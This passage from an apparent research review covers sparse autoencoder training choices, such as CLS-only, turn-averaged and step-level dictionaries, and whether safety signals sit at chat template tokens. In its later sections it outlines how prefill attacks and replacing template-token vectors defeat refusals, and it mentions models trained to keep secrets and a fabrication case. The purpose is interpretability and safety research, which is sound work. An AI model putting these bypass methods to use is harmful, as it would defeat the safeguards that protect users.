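Latents may die because there are too few examples, but a lack of variety matters too. Zhang trained CLS dictionaries the same way at earlier layers, and at block 3 only about 17 latents stayed alive. An average of 16 active latents reconstructed CLS almost perfectly. The number of images was the same, so CLS must vary in very few ways that early in the model. *Prisma* (2025), which presents an open-source toolkit for vision models, reports a similar trend in CLS dictionaries for CLIP, a model that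 matches images with text. About 5% of the latents were alive in layers 1 to 3, compared with 94% to 99% in layers 8 to 11. This fits the finding in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) that the number of latents active on CLS rises around layers 6 and 7. The results from CLIP's later layers also show that a dictionary trained only on CLS can keep most of its latents alive.

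Some researchers train a separate dictionary for each role and adjust its size. For the image model DINOv3, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a patch dictionary with 16,384 latents and up to 100 million training examples, and a CLS dictionary with 4,096 latents and 2 million examples. Each image supplies 256 patches but only one CLS token, so the CLS dictionary needs 2 million images, counting repeats, while 100 million patches need only about 390,000. The two dictionaries use different layers, so comparing them doesn't show what a combined dictionary would have missed. Other researchers use patches alone, as in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), or pool CLS, patches and registers, as in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025).

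In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on even narrower sets of positions in two small DINOv2 models. One dictionary used only register tokens, and another used only the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms. They also trained a dictionary on all the tokens of each model. Latents from registers seemed to represent objects and other high-level content, while latents from the large-norm patches seemed to represent background and texture.

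This difference is less certain than it looks, because the labels for the register dictionary apparently come from positions outside its training data. Varma and colleagues labeled each latent by having a model describe the nine patches on which it was most active, but registers correspond to no patch. They also don't check whether the dictionaries trained on all tokens contain similar latents, so they haven't shown that narrow training revealed something new. Reconstruction was worse with narrow training, unlike in Zhang's comparison. The cosine between activations and reconstructions was only about 0.63 for both narrow dictionaries.

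Varma and colleagues then removed the five most active latents for each image and measured how much the model's later activations changed. Cosine similarity to the original activations fell by 48% for the register dictionary and by 0.3% for the large-norm one. But removing the five least active register latents lowered it by 47%, so the content of the latents can't explain the drop. In a follow-up test, replacing one register with its average had little effect, while replacing two lowered the cosine similarity by about 0.5. The model seems to need most of its registers intact, regardless of what they represent.

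### Final tokens and single tasks in language models

Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for an ordinary language model, which would compare a dictionary trained only on final or template tokens with one trained on all tokens of the same chats. The dictionary in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* was read at one position, but nothing in its description suggests that it was trained only on that position. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) divides text into 32-token windows and trains on the average of the last four activations in each, so it selects positions by their place in an arbitrary window, regardless of their role.

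An older study of GPT-2 small, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), comes closer to training a dictionary on one kind of position. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained dictionaries on activations from the attention heads that solve this task, using either these sentences or ordinary web text. For the head they studied most closely, the relevant activations come from the last token of the prompt.

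With the task dictionaries, changing two to six latents was enough to control some of what the model represented, such as which name came first. The web-text dictionaries often needed 32 or more changes. The interpretable latents were similar in both. However, task dictionaries whose directions were frozen at random values did about as well as the web-text ones, so the web-text dictionaries were a weak baseline for this task. Makelov and colleagues say they didn't tune the training thoroughly. Their comparison also changes both the text and the positions, so it can't separate their effects.

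The task dictionaries also missed some features. At the last token, the head represents both the repeated name and the correct answer, and both affect its output. The dictionaries learned many latents for individual answers but few for individual repeated names, whose directions were slightly weaker. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the answer's part of the activations, more latents for repeated names appeared. Training on the right position therefore doesn't guarantee a latent for every important feature there.

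### How spare latents split a concept

A narrow training set contains fewer features, so a dictionary of the usual size has more latents than it needs. Some may die, as in Zhang's CLS dictionaries. Others may split one concept into fragments, the risk mentioned earlier for the harm signal. Makelov and colleagues found that their task dictionaries often used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names, a feature with only two values. Each latent was active on a small group of sentences with no clear common meaning, and the groups hardly overlapped.

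The latents for name order resembled each other across seeds and training sets more than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just noise from one training run. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced it with artificial data made of two round clouds of points. A dictionary with enough randomly placed latents can reach a lower loss on this data than the natural choice of two latents, one per cloud, because the extra latents also capture some of the variation within each cloud. This holds even with unlimited data, so more training examples of the same kind wouldn't necessarily prevent splitting.

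Splitting can also produce latents for combinations of features. Suppose a dictionary trains only on assistant headers, where each activation is the sum of three perpendicular features of equal strength $s$. One gives the topic of the request (10 options), another its language (5) and the third its tone (4). The dictionary can use 19 latents, with three active at a time, or $10 \times 5 \times 4 = 200$ latents, one for each combination, with only one active. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training for sparsity favors it, just as it favors merging two features that always occur together. A dictionary with 16,000 latents has ample room for these 200 if it represents only headers, whereas one trained on all text also needs latents for everything else.

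If weapons are one of the ten topics, the split dictionary has twenty latents for requests about weapons, one for each combination of language and tone, and none for weapons in general. If the combinations are equally common, each latent responds to only 5% of the requests about weapons and to nothing else. Searching for the single best latent would make it seem that the dictionary had missed the topic, but a classifier that uses all twenty would detect it perfectly.

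We can check for a split concept by testing whether its fragments are rarely active together and have related directions. In the example, two latents that share a topic and a language have a cosine of 2/3, and two that share only a topic have a cosine of 1/3. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.7, so a search for near-duplicates would miss them.

Retraining with fewer latents is a more direct test. If splitting is the problem, a smaller dictionary should contain a latent that fires on more of the requests about weapons. If the training positions never carried the information, changing the size won't help. A comparison between a position-specific dictionary and one trained on all tokens should therefore include several sizes of each. Otherwise, the position-specific dictionary can look worse at the usual size only because that size is too large for such a narrow selection of tokens.

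## What changes when a whole passage, turn or reasoning step is the training example?

Nearly every dictionary described so far learns from activations at single tokens. But much of what researchers want to find spans many tokens, such as a change of plan over several sentences or a persona that runs through a whole reply. A single-token dictionary may represent only a word that often accompanies such a pattern, since many of its latents represent common words and phrases.

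### Reasoning latents that respond to words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They compared written-out reasoning with ordinary text from the Pile, both in 64-token pieces, and picked the 100 latents whose peak activation rose most on the reasoning. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly, then inserted a few of them into the ordinary text.

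Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. Counting only large effects (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations), the range was 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations with detailed results. Even in a dictionary trained on chats and reasoning traces, for a Llama model that imitates DeepSeek-R1, 59% to 77% of the selected latents responded to inserted tokens.

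Ma and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro examine 248 latents that had not responded. For each latent, it wrote non-reasoning text that might activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that might leave it inactive. After up to ten rounds per latent, none counted as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". A persistent adversary might find counterexamples to almost any latent, so the insertion results are the stronger evidence. Ranking latents by peak strength also biased the search toward those that spike on one token, and 64 tokens may be too few to contain both a plan and its revision.

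Sparsity may favor cue words too. In Ma and colleagues' simplified model, a reasoning activation contains a cue of strength $a$ in a fixed direction, plus a part of strength $b$ that points a different way each time. This variable part is spread over $D$ dimensions, so each of its coordinates is about $b/\sqrt{D}$. An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ sets every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the rest by $\lambda/2$. With $a = b = 1$, $D = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but the variable part loses more than 99% of its squared strength. This happens even if the dictionary has every direction it needs. However, the model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction, which is part of what the experiments were meant to test.

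### What averaging keeps and what it dilutes

One remedy is to train on the average activation of a passage of $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t .$$

The average of a passage's token activations has as many dimensions as a single activation, so the autoencoder needs no changes. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, with a topic signal on every token. Each token also has a signal for its own word, and one token has a signal that the request is harmful. All these signals are perpendicular to each other.

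| Signal | Tokens that have it | Strength there | Strength in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Each word | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Warning | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |

On an ordinary token, the topic supplies 4 of the 29 units of squared strength, or 14%. In the average, it still supplies 4, but the 100 word signals together supply only 0.25. If we leave out the warning, the topic's share rises to 94%. A dictionary trained on such averages can therefore reduce its reconstruction error much more by representing topics than by representing words.

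Averaging also divides the warning's strength by a hundred, and its squared strength by ten thousand. A higher frequency partly offsets this, because the warning is now present in the passage's only training example instead of in one of a hundred. The earlier rule multiplies a feature's frequency by the loss saved each time, so averaging multiplies the value of a latent for a signal that lasts $m$ of the passage's $n$ tokens by $m/n$. The latent for the warning is worth a hundredth of what it was, and the latent for the topic is worth the same. A refusal signal confined to the assistant header would be weakened in the same way.

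Averaging activations over a passage preserves whatever persists across its tokens, including surface features such as the language, a bulleted layout or a word that recurs in every sentence. Massive activations can also remain in the average. If one token's activation vector is 100 times as long as the others, its contribution to an average over 100 tokens is as long as a typical token's activation.

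In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured dilution with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. They applied it to activations averaged over windows of different widths in versions of Qwen3 8B. Some versions had been trained to keep a secret word, which the descriptions revealed mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. The descriptions revealed the word less often as the window widened. In other chats, the model had invented a fact because a tool was broken. Signs of the invention ran through the whole invented passage, and the descriptions revealed them more often as the window widened, until it was wider than the passage. The fabrication results varied a lot between training runs, but both patterns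 are consistent with the arithmetic of dilution. Including averages of several widths in the autoencoder's training data improved recovery of the secret word from wide windows.

### One example per turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a dictionary on one average activation per assistant turn, taken from layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B's chat version on the LMSYS-Chat-1M chats. This gave about 1.58 million examples, compared with 266 million for a single-token dictionary on the same chats. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, so the turn-averaged one had about 48 different examples per latent and the single-token one had about 8,100. Koriagin and colleagues' single-token dictionaries needed about 1,250 examples per latent, but a dictionary trained on averages may need fewer because averages vary in fewer ways.

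In one test turn, the assistant named 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the labels of the single-token dictionary's latents for the turn mentioned digits and arithmetic but no mistake. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, and the latent might be responding to a kind of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong rather than to the mistake itself. Running the dictionary on correct answers to the same puzzles would settle this.

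They also compared the dictionaries on 2,000 unseen turns. In one test, a language model received a summary of a turn and two lists of latent descriptions, and chose the list that covered the turn more completely. In another, it was given one list and picked the matching text from ten. The table includes a nested dictionary, in which half of the latents must reconstruct turn averages and the full set must reconstruct single tokens. Error here is squared error divided by the average squared length of the activations, so a dictionary that always outputs zeros would score 1.

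| Measure | Turn-averaged | Single-token | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on turn averages | 0.097 | 0.355 | 0.116 |
| Error on single tokens | 1.799 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| Comparisons won for coverage | 87.9% | 67.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct text picked from ten | 73.9% | 95.0% | 70.6% |

The turn-averaged dictionary described turns more completely but lost the details that distinguish one text from another. It reconstructed single-token activations worse than outputting zeros would, so it is unsuitable for finding the token at which something happened. The nested dictionary reconstructed both kinds of activation nearly as well as the dictionaries trained on each kind alone, but its descriptions did poorly in both tests.

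The coverage result depends on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, the win rate for turn averages fell to 49.1%, no better than chance, though a second judge still favored turn averages under the same conditions. A measure based on text similarity, which needs no judge, also put turn averages first, but only by 0.663 to 0.647. The format of the summaries also suits general descriptions, because another language model wrote them in 24 fields, such as tone, purpose and structure, with instructions not to quote the text.

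With 128 active latents per token, a 30,000-token document yields up to 3.8 million latent strengths, while its average yields about 128. Der and colleagues averaged whole documents of this size and still got sensible topics, even though the documents were roughly 150 times as long as a typical training turn. In a financial document, the turn-averaged dictionary had an active latent for macroeconomics that was missing from the single-token list. They chose the two documents they present from about 50.

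They also traced how latents influenced one another in a 14-turn chat in which the model went from refusing to complying to producing repetitive nonsense. With turn averages, they could trace the nonsense back through a latent for jailbreak prompts to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. With the single-token version, they reached latents for chemical names and JSON, a data format. This was only one conversation, and they chose the path by hand. In a test on 300 chats, the estimated influences matched the effects of interventions less closely for turn averages than for the other two dictionaries.

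At four layers, dictionaries trained only on assistant turns had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on user turns as on assistant turns. Adding user turns to the training data cut the error on user turns by more than half without increasing the error on assistant turns. A dictionary meant to detect manipulative requests should therefore be trained on user turns too.

For known traits, single-token dictionaries can do about as well. Der and colleagues compared a model's replies when told to be evil with its replies when told to be kind, and ranked latents by how much their activity differed. In both dictionaries, several latents for harmful or jailbroken personas ranked near the top.

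### Passages and their neighbors

Ordinary text has no turns, so *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts documents from the Pile into passages of 32 to 512 tokens. It trains dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens each time. The model reads each passage separately, so no passage can affect another's activations.

Their Mean-Chunk dictionary reconstructs a passage's own average. Their Cross-Chunk dictionary also receives that average, but has to predict the average of the neighboring passage. Suppose the two averages are

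$$\bar{x}_A = c + u_A, \qquad \bar{x}_B = c + u_B ,$$

where $c$ is what the passages share, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are unrelated details that average zero. A latent for $u_A$ helps Mean-Chunk but does nothing for Cross-Chunk's loss, however strong the detail is. Cross-Chunk can therefore miss even a long event if it leaves no trace in the next passage. It may also learn surface features that neighbors share, such as formatting.

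Comparing Mean-Chunk with an ordinary single-token dictionary isolates the effect of averaging. Wang, Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and had a language model examine ten texts that strongly activated each one. A latent counted as high-level if one concept explained at least six of the texts and no simple rule about wording was enough. Averaging raised the share of such latents from 17.2% to 34.8%. Adding prediction of the neighbor gave no further gain. The share was 29.5% to 34.4% across three versions that weighted the prediction differently.

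Prediction helped with a different task, recognizing related texts. For each of 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, Wang, Yang and colleagues looked at ten papers with similar active latents. On average, 66.7% came from the same field with the single-token dictionary, 66.6% with Mean-Chunk and 70.6% with Cross-Chunk, so averaging alone didn't help. Another test was to match a passage to its partner from the same document among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the partner in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best single-token method.

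**Backtracking without cue words.** Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether latents could detect reasoning without its cue words, the problem that Ma and colleagues raised. A language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. For each kind, the researchers used 400 passages to choose one latent per dictionary and kept 100 for testing. They then had the test passages rewritten to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's backtracking latent detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while the latents from two single-token dictionaries detected less than 5%.

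The test is harder for the single-token dictionaries because the rewrites removed the words that had activated their chosen latents, but not specifically the words that had contributed most to Mean-Chunk's latents. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the test reflects practice, because people want to find reasoning that has no telltale words. On the original passages, a single-token method had the highest recall.

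Backtracking also seems to be a favorable case. A combined score averages the share of reasoning passages detected when they have no cue words and the share of passages correctly ignored when they have cue words but no reasoning. A latent that never activated would score 50%. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the ordinary single-token dictionary scored 46.6%, and the three versions that combined averaging with prediction scored 59.2% to 64.0%. Averaging over passages therefore seems to make latents depend less on cue words, but they are still far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

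The first token may also distort the averages, which include every position except padding. The model processes each passage separately, so each average includes a first token. If Qwen3.5 gives that token an activation 100 times as long as the others, as some earlier Qwen models suggest it might, the token adds about 3 times the usual activation length to the average of a 32-token passage, but only 0.2 times to that of a 512-token passage. Passage length could then cause the largest difference between averages. Scaling each activation to length 1 before averaging, as Bazzani and Mossing did, would prevent this.

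### Rebuilding the text of a reasoning step

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encode each reasoning step as one sparse vector without averaging. They split solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks, then use an encoder and a decoder that both start as copies of a small language model. The encoder takes a step and everything before it and produces the vector. The decoder takes the earlier text and the vector and has to reproduce the step. Since the decoder already has the context, the vector only needs to supply what the step adds.

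This seems to work as intended. When Yang and colleagues gave the decoder a vector from one problem and the context of another, language-model judges found almost none of the first problem's background in the output. The vector can also keep a brief detail, because the decoder has to reproduce every word of the step.

But the method reconstructs text, so its latents needn't correspond to anything in the activations of the model under study. They are also much less sparse than usual. On average, 16% to 29% of them are active, compared with 0.4% in the turn-averaged dictionary.

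Yang and colleagues tested the step vectors by training small classifiers on them. These predicted a step's length with a typical error of about 2 tokens, compared with about 26 for classifiers trained on single-token latents. A large gap is expected, because a vector that lets the decoder rewrite the step must contain information about its length. Step vectors had a smaller lead in predicting correctness on grade-school mathematics, with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for single-token latents and 70% for always giving the more common answer. On harder problems, single-token latents did slightly better, at 87% compared with 83% to 86% for step vectors.

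Yang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that language models partly represent whether a step is correct before writing it, because the encoder takes the finished step as input.

### Linking neighboring tokens

A dictionary can also train on single tokens while learning to represent neighboring tokens similarly. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), the first 20% of latents are also trained to have similar strengths on two adjacent tokens and different strengths on tokens from other texts in the batch. The other 80% can represent whatever remains, so a one-token event can still get a latent. Because the extra training compares adjacent tokens, shuffling has to keep each pair together.

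On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the temporal dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries did. In Gemma, it explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two ordinary designs. Its latents were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each Pythia token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbor, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

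They also joined unrelated texts into one sequence and found that some latents activated by an earlier text stayed active in later ones. They suggest that the model itself retains the old context. If so, dictionaries trained on packed documents may learn from this retained context.

Latents that are consistent between neighboring tokens aren't necessarily more abstract. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' test, about 17% of latents were high-level in both the temporal dictionary and the ordinary single-token one. Their models and dictionary sizes differed from the original study's, so their result doesn't directly contradict that study.

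The methods above all fix in advance how long a feature should last, or which latents should be steady. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent learn its own duration. If a latent's strength at token $t$, computed in the usual way, is $a_t$, its running state is

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)(a_t - s_{t-1}) .$$

At each token, a latent's state moves part of the way toward its new strength, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from all the latents' states. Training sets a separate $\lambda$ for each latent, between 0 and 0.999. A latent with $\lambda = 0$ responds only to the current token, while one with $\lambda = 0.99$ averages over roughly the last 100 tokens.

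Most latents learned short durations, and a few learned long ones. The slowest 1% predicted the current subject almost as well as latents that Luo and colleagues selected using the subject labels. In a test with prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document to hijack a model), the slow latents kept the injection detectable long after it appeared.

A slow latent still dilutes a brief event. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a one-token signal of strength 5 adds only 0.05 to the state, the same amount it would add to an average over 100 tokens. But the same dictionary also has fast latents, which can represent the event at full strength. The drawback is that training needs unbroken sequences, 256 tokens long in these experiments, so the experimenter can't shuffle individual activations or drop positions from the middle of a text without changing the latents' states.

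## Does safety-relevant computation sit in tokens that are often excluded?

Turn markers, role names and the line breaks between turns have almost no meaning of their own, so they look like tokens that a dictionary can do without. Experiments on chat models suggest that this could be a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chat models hold states that matter for safety, such as an upcoming refusal, at tokens with little meaning.
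2. Some dictionaries never train on those tokens.
3. Such a dictionary may therefore have no latent for these states, and a researcher who searches it may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have them.

### A signal of harm at the assistant header

Some evidence comes from prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Many chat models refuse a harmful request at the start of a reply but continue a harmful answer that has already begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) found that a 25-token prefill cut the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from nearly 100% to below 10%.

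They also found that inserting an assistant header in the middle of the harmful reply brings the refusals back. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a prefill of 100 tokens. With the inserted header, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

To find out why this works, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. They stopped each reply at 20 points and recorded activations at the last generated token and at an assistant header inserted there. Probes on the header classified held-out conversations as harmful or harmless with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the last generated token did substantially worse in every model family tested.

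Part of this gap may arise because the header is always the same. The last token of an unfinished reply can be any word, so the probe has to separate the signal of harm from the differences between words. At the header, only the context varies, so an equally strong signal would be easier to read. But an inserted line break is also the same every time, and in Llama 3.1 8B it worked much less well than header tokens. The header therefore seems to contain more information about harm than other fixed tokens do. The role name "assistant" often gave the best results, sometimes better than the header's last token.

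These results apply less directly to dictionaries than they seem to, because the signal was strongest at headers in the middle of a reply, which ordinary chats almost never contain. A dictionary's training data could include every template token from a million chats and still contain few such headers. In an ordinary chat, the header comes before the reply, but at most one of the 20 points in each conversation was at the start of the reply. When Zhang and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start and separated only as the reply grew, although a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in the full activation.

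The internal signal of harm can also be present when the model complies with a harmful request. In a DeepSeek model, inserting the header was less effective at producing refusals, but a probe on the header still caught nearly all the harmful replies.

### Do models use what the header holds?

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested for such reliance in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length and studied the template tokens between the instruction and the reply.

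When the instruction was harmful, many heads at the last of these tokens shifted attention from the instruction to the template. One head in Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless instruction, but to "assistant" in the header when the instruction was harmful.

In the attention formula from the beginning, a head adds up vectors $v_j$ from earlier positions. Leong and colleagues next replaced these vectors with ones from a harmless instruction while the model processed a harmful one. They did this either at the instruction's tokens or at the template tokens, and measured how far the last token's activation moved toward compliance. Replacing the template vectors in a few important heads had a large effect, while replacing the instruction vectors had little. In most models, the gap remained large as they changed more heads.

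They then replaced the template vectors while the models wrote complete replies to harmful requests. The models complied about as often as they did under specialized jailbreaks, or more often. The replacement also worked well on two Llama 3 models that had resisted some of the jailbreaks.

However, the comparison between the instruction and the template covers only the last step of the computation. When Leong and colleagues replaced the instruction's vectors, they left the template's vectors unchanged, including any information already carried over from the harmful instruction. The result shows that the last token relies mainly on the template and much less on the user's words directly, but it doesn't show that the signal originates in the template. Since the template is identical in every chat, anything in its vectors that distinguishes one request from another must have come from the user's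 words.

Jailbreaks also change activations at these tokens. Leong and colleagues used probes to classify activations at the last five template positions in Llama 3 8B. Successful jailbreaks reduced the share classified as harmful at all five. When a jailbreak failed, the share near the end of the template started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level for ordinary harmful requests. Many dictionaries are trained on middle-layer activations, so including template tokens in the training data might help distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

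### Latents that are active between turns

The studies above used probes and interventions, not dictionaries. Crosscoders provide more direct evidence. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent has one strength shared by both models but a separate direction for each. If a latent's direction in one model is close to zero in length, the latent represents something that probably exists only in the other model.

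*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on a mixture of web text and chats. It found that 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens.

An L1 penalty can shrink a crosscoder latent's direction in the base model to zero even when the base model has the feature, which makes the latent look chat-only. Most of the apparently chat-only latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The 40% figure comes from a BatchTopK crosscoder, which largely avoided this problem.

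Several of its chat-only latents concern safety or the model's view of itself. One reached an activation strength of 57 when a prompt asked the model "When were you scared?" but only 16 when the question was about people in general. Others responded to different reasons for refusing. For example, a latent for stereotypes was strongly active when a user expressed dislike of French people, but not when a user asked how to build a bomb.

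Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behavior depends on template tokens. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, replaced only those at template tokens with the chat model's, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This removed about half the difference in predictions near the start of the reply. The replacement worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token.

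Neither result is specifically about safety. A base model has probably seen few chats in this format, so many chat-only latents may represent the format itself, such as the start of the assistant's turn. For the same reason, the base model's activations may be least suitable at template tokens. If so, replacing them there would help even if those tokens carried no information about refusals. The 40% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of these latents that are both safety-relevant and active mainly on template tokens.

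Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) have since looked for latents at these positions deliberately. In *Many Are My Names*, they studied how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant, the personas users assign to it and the characters in its stories. They used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and read latents at "you", "I" and the five tokens between the user's message and the reply: an end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the role name "model" and another line break. They chose these positions partly because Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had found that the token just before the reply predicts which emotion the model will express.

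Danilov and colleagues kept latents that were active in a large share of samples, differed between the settings and, at the five tokens between turns, didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. They also required each latent to have a consistent effect when they steered the model with it. The last line break became much more important in later layers:

| Layer | Latents kept | Of these, at the last line break |
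|---|---|---|
| 9 | 108 | 18 (17%) |
| 17 | 225 | 83 (37%) |
| 22 | 196 | 90 (46%) |

Some of the retained latents could make a persona drop its role and speak as the assistant. Others switched the model into an immersive state typical of roleplay and stories. In Gemma, this state sometimes appeared in ordinary chats when a user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant's replies became theatrical.

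These counts don't show that a line break holds more than an ordinary word, because Danilov and colleagues examined only a few kinds of token. They also steered the model at every position, so the effects could come from other tokens. But the study shows that Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries, whatever their training mask was, have meaningful latents that are active between turns.

### Which exclusions matter?

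Excluding BOS and padding can't hide how the model responds to the user's request, because BOS comes before the request and padding contains no text. Leong and colleagues also ignored the part of the template before the user's message.

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope drop BOS and end-of-sequence tokens, and *Qwen-Scope* filters by norm. The clearest case of a large release dropping template tokens comes from Lieberum and colleagues, who masked the user header for one chat model. That header never changes, so masking it lost no information about the text.

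None of these releases states that it drops assistant headers. Dictionaries more often miss these headers because of the text they are trained on. Llama Scope, *Qwen-Scope* and the GPT-4o dictionary all used pretraining documents, in which assistant headers in the model's own format are probably rare or absent. A dictionary trained without a mask can therefore have the same gap as one that masks every template token.

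The table shows how different choices would affect the five tokens that Danilov and colleagues examined, assuming the tokenizer registers the two markers as special tokens.

| Choice | End-of-turn marker | Line break | Start-of-turn marker | "model" | Last line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop BOS and padding | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Drop end-of-sequence tokens | Depends on the code | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
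| Drop all special tokens | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Drop all template tokens | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Use only plain documents | Absent | Not between turns | Absent | Not as a role name | Not between turns |

Dropping all special tokens still leaves the role name, where Zhang and colleagues often found their clearest signal of harm, and the last line break, where Danilov and colleagues found many latents. Training on plain documents can do more damage, because the dictionary sees many line breaks but none just before an assistant's reply.

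Researchers can also miss safety-relevant computation after training, by ignoring some positions when they read the latents. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses dictionaries trained on chats to study the effects of alignment training. Its analysis leaves out special tokens, early template positions and any position where the same token appears across many prompts. This rule would exclude an assistant header, which is the same in every prompt. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows the benchmark SAEBench and leaves BOS, end-of-sequence tokens and padding out of its evaluations, which should matter much less. These exclusions are easy to reverse, because researchers can rerun the same dictionary with the missing positions included.

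### Can a dictionary read a token it never trained on?

A dictionary can learn a direction from one kind of token and then detect it at another if the model uses the same direction at both. Leong and colleagues' results suggest that the model sometimes does. They applied probes trained at the end of the template in Llama 3 8B to the first 50 tokens of replies. Probes from the middle layers could still tell harmful replies from harmless ones with fairly high accuracy.

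The direction also affected the model's behavior within replies. Leong and colleagues monitored replies with a probe and added its direction whenever it detected harm. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama 3 8B. A dictionary trained on the words of harmful replies might therefore learn a direction that also matters at the header, if the training text contained enough such replies.

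But a shared direction isn't sufficient, because each latent also has a threshold. Suppose that the activation at some kind of token is $h + s\,u$, where $h$ is the average activation for harmless requests at that kind of token, $u$ is the direction of harm and $s$ is its strength. A ReLU latent with encoder direction $e$ and bias $b$ then has the strength

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((e \cdot h + b) + s\,(e \cdot u)\big).$$

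The first bracket is constant for each kind of token. Training adjusts it for the tokens in the training set, but not for the header if the header is missing from that set. In the made-up example below, harm always adds 3 to the sum inside the ReLU, and the latent is active if the sum is positive.

| Kind of token | Constant | Sum, harmless request | Sum, harmful request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
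| Ordinary words (in training) | −1 | −1 | 2 | Active only for harm |
| Header, case A | −4 | −4 | −1 | Never active |
| Header, case B | 1 | 1 | 4 | Always active |

In case A, the latent does not indicate harm at the header, although the model uses the same direction there. In case B, the latent is stronger for harmful requests, so the signal would show up in its average strength but not in how often it is active. To be active under TopK, the latent must also be stronger than most others at the header, including any that the unfamiliar activation triggers by accident.

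A probe is easier to transfer than a dictionary because a researcher can choose a new threshold for each kind of token. So Leong and colleagues' transfer results make it more likely, but don't show, that a dictionary could work on an excluded header. Researchers would have to run a dictionary at the header to find out. The outcome may also depend on how unusual the excluded tokens are. As we saw earlier, dictionaries trained without large-norm tokens failed badly on them, but a header whose activation has an ordinary norm may be easier.

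### Refusal also depends on the user's words

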